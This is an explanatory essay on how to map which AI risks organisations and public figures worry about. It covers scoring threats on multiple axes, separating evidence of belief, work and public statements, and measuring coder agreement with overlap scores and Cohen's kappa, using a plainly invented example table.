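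Fewer than 10% of the 40 interviewees, so at most three people, said they prioritised "superintelligent" or "runaway" AI. Shevin and colleagues suggest this may be because they mostly spoke to people concerned with nearer-term risks. However, most interviewees did worry about how many decisions governments, companies and individuals are handing over to AI systems that are far from superintelligent. This resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and Shevin and colleagues see it as a possible bridge between the camps. A map of the interviewees would put more than half of them under "loss of control" if that label included handing over decisions in this way, and at most three if it didn't.

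The words people use can also lead to sorting mistakes. One interviewee spoke of dangerous "power accumulation", but meant that very decentralised AI could give many people access to weapons of mass destruction, which belongs under misuse. Another doubted that the word "democracy" appeared on their organisation's website, and preferred to talk about helping communities govern themselves. A keyword search for the category names would have misclassified the first interviewee and missed the second.

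### Two ways of labelling organisations

The report's appendix lists more than 130 organisations, mainly American, that interviewees and others close to the research recommended. It groups them under 17 headings of quite different kinds. "Auditing & Evaluation" describes an activity, "Labor" a part of society, "Regrantors and Pooled Funds" a role, and "European Efforts" a region. The heading closest to one of the five labels is "Safety & Systemic Risk".

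Four organisations are listed under that heading, including the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. METR, which assesses catastrophic risks from AI systems' autonomous capabilities, is listed under auditing. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how advanced AI will develop, is under "Generalist / Multi-Issue". A funder who counted only the four would underestimate how many groups work on loss of control.

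Groups that worry about power concentration are harder still to find, because they have no heading of their own. "Political Economy" includes groups that approach AI through competition policy or economic justice, such as the AI Now Institute. The AI & Democracy Foundation, which believes that AI could lead to "immense power concentration", is listed among the generalists. To find all of these groups, a reader would have to go through every description.

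Shevin and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the categories are imperfect and that organisations in one often work in others. They also add cross-references for particular programmes. The labour section, for example, points to the Labor Futures Program at Data & Society, whose main entry is elsewhere. Recording programmes separately is a good idea, since a large institute may have one team working on elections and another on weapons. But the generalist section is the longest in the directory, and its heading shows only that the groups in it don't fit under one of the others.

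Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) labelled companies more systematically in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* They studied the annual filings in which American public companies must tell investors about their most significant risks. They chose 50 of more than 7,000 companies for close reading: the ten largest technology firms, 20 random companies, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. After removing headings and vague remarks, they had 444 sentences.

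Two researchers independently gave each sentence one or more of four labels: legal, competitive, reputational or societal risk. They then used the MIT repository's categories to describe the societal risks in more detail. In the repository itself, each risk had only one category.

Labelling sentences made it possible to measure how much attention each risk received. Most of the big technology firms mentioned all four kinds, so a table showing only which risks each firm mentioned would have made these firms look nearly identical and equally concerned about every risk. On average, a big technology firm's filing had 17 sentences on legal risks, 11 on competitive risks, eight on societal risks and two on reputation. A map of organisations also needs to show how much attention each group gives each threat, since nearly every group that works on AI will mention misuse somewhere.

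### What a signature shows

The most famous list of people worried about AI is probably the one attached to a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The Center verified the signatures by email or personal contact, so the list is reliable evidence of who signed.

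They are evidence about severity, however. The sentence doesn't name a mechanism, so someone who fears an escaped AI system could sign it alongside someone who fears an AI-designed virus. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* cites a New York Times interview in which the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the statement was deliberately short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

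A signature also doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is. One signatory might put the chance at 1% and another at 50%, and both could want governments to make reducing the risk a priority. A signature doesn't show that extinction is the signatory's main concern either. The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), mentions a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and presents the statement as a way to start discussing the most severe ones.

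A missing signature is even harder to interpret. No leaders from Meta had signed when the Center published the statement. They may have thought the risk was small, disliked the wording, or not wanted to endorse it publicly. Someone who most fears a permanent dictatorship might also have declined, because the statement covers only extinction. It is therefore safest to record a signature as "extinction" in a severity column and leave the mechanism columns blank until there is other evidence.

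### One signatory with several threats

For one signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, there is plenty of other evidence. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considers worth reading more for its remedies than its warnings. Quartz sorts those warnings into five groups. Four of them show how badly a single label would fit:

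| Risk in the essay | Closest label |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of control |
| Misuse by individuals, particularly in biology | Misuse |
| Misuse by states, especially authoritarian ones | Power concentration, perhaps also democratic erosion |
| Economic disruption | None; it could contribute to several |

News reports emphasise different parts of the essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), for instance, lists massive job loss first among Amodei's warnings. A coder who relied on that article might classify him under economic threats, while one who had only the 2023 signature would have no mechanism to record.

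A public essay still isn't necessarily a direct record of what its author believes. Quartz reads Amodei's essay partly as a positioning statement, in which the head of a leading AI company warns about a gold rush he is helping to lead and presents his own firm as the one that worries. The extinction statement had met similar suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Readers can't determine motives from the text alone, but someone mapping stakeholders only needs to record that Amodei said these things to the public in January 2026.

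In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi complains that, after all its warnings, his essay essentially affirms a commitment to racing, on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. That is a criticism of his conduct, and it doesn't show that his worries are insincere. Someone who is sure that a dangerous technology is coming might sincerely conclude that it would be better to build it himself. He might be wrong, but the map would need a separate column to record that.

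### Belief, work and public statements

A map can therefore record at least three different things about an actor, each with its own kind of evidence:

| What the map records | Where the evidence comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What they believe | Anonymous surveys and confidential interviews | Nobody can link an answer to a named person or organisation |
| What they work on | Budgets, staff, publications | They may follow the available money or skills |
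| What they say to an audience | Essays, signed statements, company filings | They choose what to say to that audience |

The three can differ without anybody being dishonest. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed the extinction statement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the filings of 50 companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and found no mention of dangerous AI capabilities. Companies only have to tell investors about risks to their own business, and fear of lawsuits may discourage them from saying more. An executive who signs a statement also doesn't necessarily speak for the whole company. Companies would therefore appear worried about regulation and competitors on a map based on the filings, but about extinction on one based on signatures.

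Belief is the hardest of the three to record for a named person or organisation. Shevin and colleagues list their 40 interviewees but quote them anonymously. This presumably made people more candid, but it also means nobody can use the quotes to place a particular foundation on a map. Even a sincere answer depends on the question, since a researcher can think extinction is fairly likely and still name fake videos as her top worry.

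Some documents contain little information about anyone's concerns. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It found 64,116 descriptions with a section related to risk, but in 52,983 of these the developer had left the standard template unchanged. A program that only checked for a risk section would count these unchanged templates as evidence that their developers care about risk. An unchanged template doesn't show that a developer is unconcerned either, so the developer's concerns should be recorded as "unknown".

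### An invented map of six organisations

Suppose two researchers read everything they can find on six organisations and score each organisation's concern about each of four threats. A score of 0 means no sign of concern, 1 a passing concern, 2 a substantial concern and 3 a main concern.

| Organisation | Loss of control | Power concentration | Misuse | Democratic erosion | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
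| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Loss of control |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Power concentration |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Tie |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Misuse |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Democratic erosion |
| **Scores of 2 or more** | **3** | **5** | **2** | **3** | |
| **Clear top concern** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | |

More organisations have a substantial concern about power concentration (five of the six) than about any other threat, but it is the clear top concern of only organisation 2. A map that gave each organisation one label would show four threats with one organisation each, and two organisations that are hard to place because their top concerns are tied. Depending on how the mapmaker broke those ties, power concentration would get one, two or three organisations, and readers would not see that five have a substantial concern about it.

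To see which organisations might work together, the researchers can compare them in pairs. They treat an organisation as holding a concern if its score is at least 2, then divide the number of concerns both organisations hold by the number that at least one holds. The result runs from 0 (no shared concerns) to 1 (the same concerns).

Organisations 1 and 2 both have substantial concerns about loss of control and power concentration. Organisation 1 adds misuse and organisation 2 adds democratic erosion, so they share two concerns out of four and score 0.5. Single labels would put them in different boxes as if they had nothing in common. Other pairs come out as follows:

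| Pair | Shared concerns | All concerns held by either | Overlap | Would single labels separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 and 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | Depends on how the tie is broken |
| 2 and 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 and 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Depends on how the tie is broken |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Yes |

Organisations 3 and 6 have exactly the same substantial concerns and are the best-matched pair on the map. If the mapmaker breaks organisation 3's tie in favour of power concentration, these two end up apart, as do organisations 2 and 4, which share no substantial concerns.

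The measure depends on where the researchers set the threshold. The overlap between organisations 1 and 2 falls to 0 if they count only scores of 3, and rises to 0.75 if they count every score of 1 or more. They can avoid this problem by using the scores directly. For each threat, they take the lower of the two scores, add these up, and divide by the sum of the higher scores. For organisations 1 and 2, the lower scores add up to 5 and the higher ones to 10, which again gives 0.5. For organisations 3 and 6, the same method gives 5 divided by 7, or 0.71. That seems fairer than 1, because organisation 3 cares somewhat more about power concentration.

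Two organisations that worry about many of the same threats may still want different policies. One group might respond to power concentration by trying to break up the largest AI companies, and another by trying to put the most advanced AI under government control. Organisations that worry about different threats can also want the same policies. Shevin and colleagues advise funders with different views on specific harms to look for goals and solutions they share, such as better measurement and testing of AI systems. A campaigner therefore needs to record what each organisation proposes as well as which threats it worries about.

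### A procedure for recording concerns

The examples above suggest a way to build a map that other people can check and reuse:

1. Choose the unit. For a large institute, score each programme separately. For a company, keep the chief executive's personal statements apart from the company's documents.
2. Score every threat from 0 to 3, with a written definition for each score. Use a separate mark for "unknown", so that a missing document doesn't look like a lack of concern.
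3. Put severity in its own column, and state the threshold, such as extinction or a million deaths.
4. For each score, give the source and its date, and say whether it shows belief, work or a public statement.
5. Have two people score everything independently, and publish how far they agreed before they discussed their differences.

For the invented organisation 1, the record might look like this:

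| Item | Entry | Source and date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 3 | Annual report, March 2026: half the budget | Work |
| Power concentration | 2 | Annual report, March 2026: one of four programmes | Work |
| Misuse | 2 | Letter to a parliamentary committee, June 2026 | Public statement |
| Democratic erosion | 0 | No mention in either document | Work and public statement |
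| Severity | Extinction | Director's signature, May 2023 | Public statement by one person |

A reader who trusts budgets more than letters can now drop the score for misuse, which raises the overlap with organisation 2 from 0.5 to 0.67. The reader can also see from the dates that the entry for severity is three years older than the rest, so the organisation may have a different director by now.

Measuring agreement takes a little care, because two coders will agree quite often by luck. If hardly any organisation works on a certain threat, both will enter 0 almost every time, whether or not they understand the definition. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most there could have been:

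kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The figures from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show why it's worth calculating:

| Label | Observed agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal risk | 90% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Competitive risk | 82% | 0.60 | 55% |
| Reputational risk | 95.5% | 0.75 | 82% |
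| Societal risk | 93% | 0.82 | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The coders agreed most often about reputation, partly because few sentences mentioned it. Two people who mostly left the label off would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance. Kappa was higher for societal and legal risks than for reputation, and lowest for competitive risk, which suggests that the definition of competitive risk needs work. For a map with scores from 0 to 3, weighted kappa would be better, because it treats a disagreement between 2 and 3 as less serious than one between 0 and 3.

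Coders will agree less if the rules force them to choose between overlapping categories. Rao and colleagues had a language model sort the MIT repository's risks into its seven broad domains, and the results matched the human coding 83% of the time. They found that many of the mismatches weren't clearly mistakes. One entry was about how AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The model labelled it misinformation and the human coders labelled it discrimination, and both labels were right. The model and the coders could have agreed on this entry if the rules had allowed several labels.

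### When a single label is enough

To score the 130 or so organisations in the Packard directory on four threats, two coders would have to make about 1,040 judgements between them and find a source for each. One coder giving each organisation a single label would make about 130. Single labels are reasonable for a directory that people mainly use to look up names, especially if the directory includes cross-references and descriptions. A list with one heading per organisation is also quicker to read than a page of scores.

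A more serious argument for single labels is that they force people to set priorities. An organisation that fills in its own entry has an incentive to claim strong concern about all four threats, particularly if funders will see the map. If everybody scores 3 on everything, every pair has an overlap of 1 and the map is useless. Asking "Which one would you keep if you lost half your budget?" gets a more informative answer.

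A single label works well when someone has to choose one category. A foundation that has to assign each grant to one department, for example, can reasonably go by the organisation's largest budget line. A single label also works when one concern clearly dominates. Organisation 4 scores 3 on misuse and no more than 1 on anything else, so the label "misuse" leaves out almost nothing.

Giving each organisation a single label works badly for counting how many care about a threat, or for finding allies, because both depend on the second and third concerns that the label leaves out. Mapmakers who want to make organisations prioritise can keep this information by asking each one to divide 100 points among the threats and also to score each threat separately. They can derive single labels from the scores later, but cannot do the reverse.
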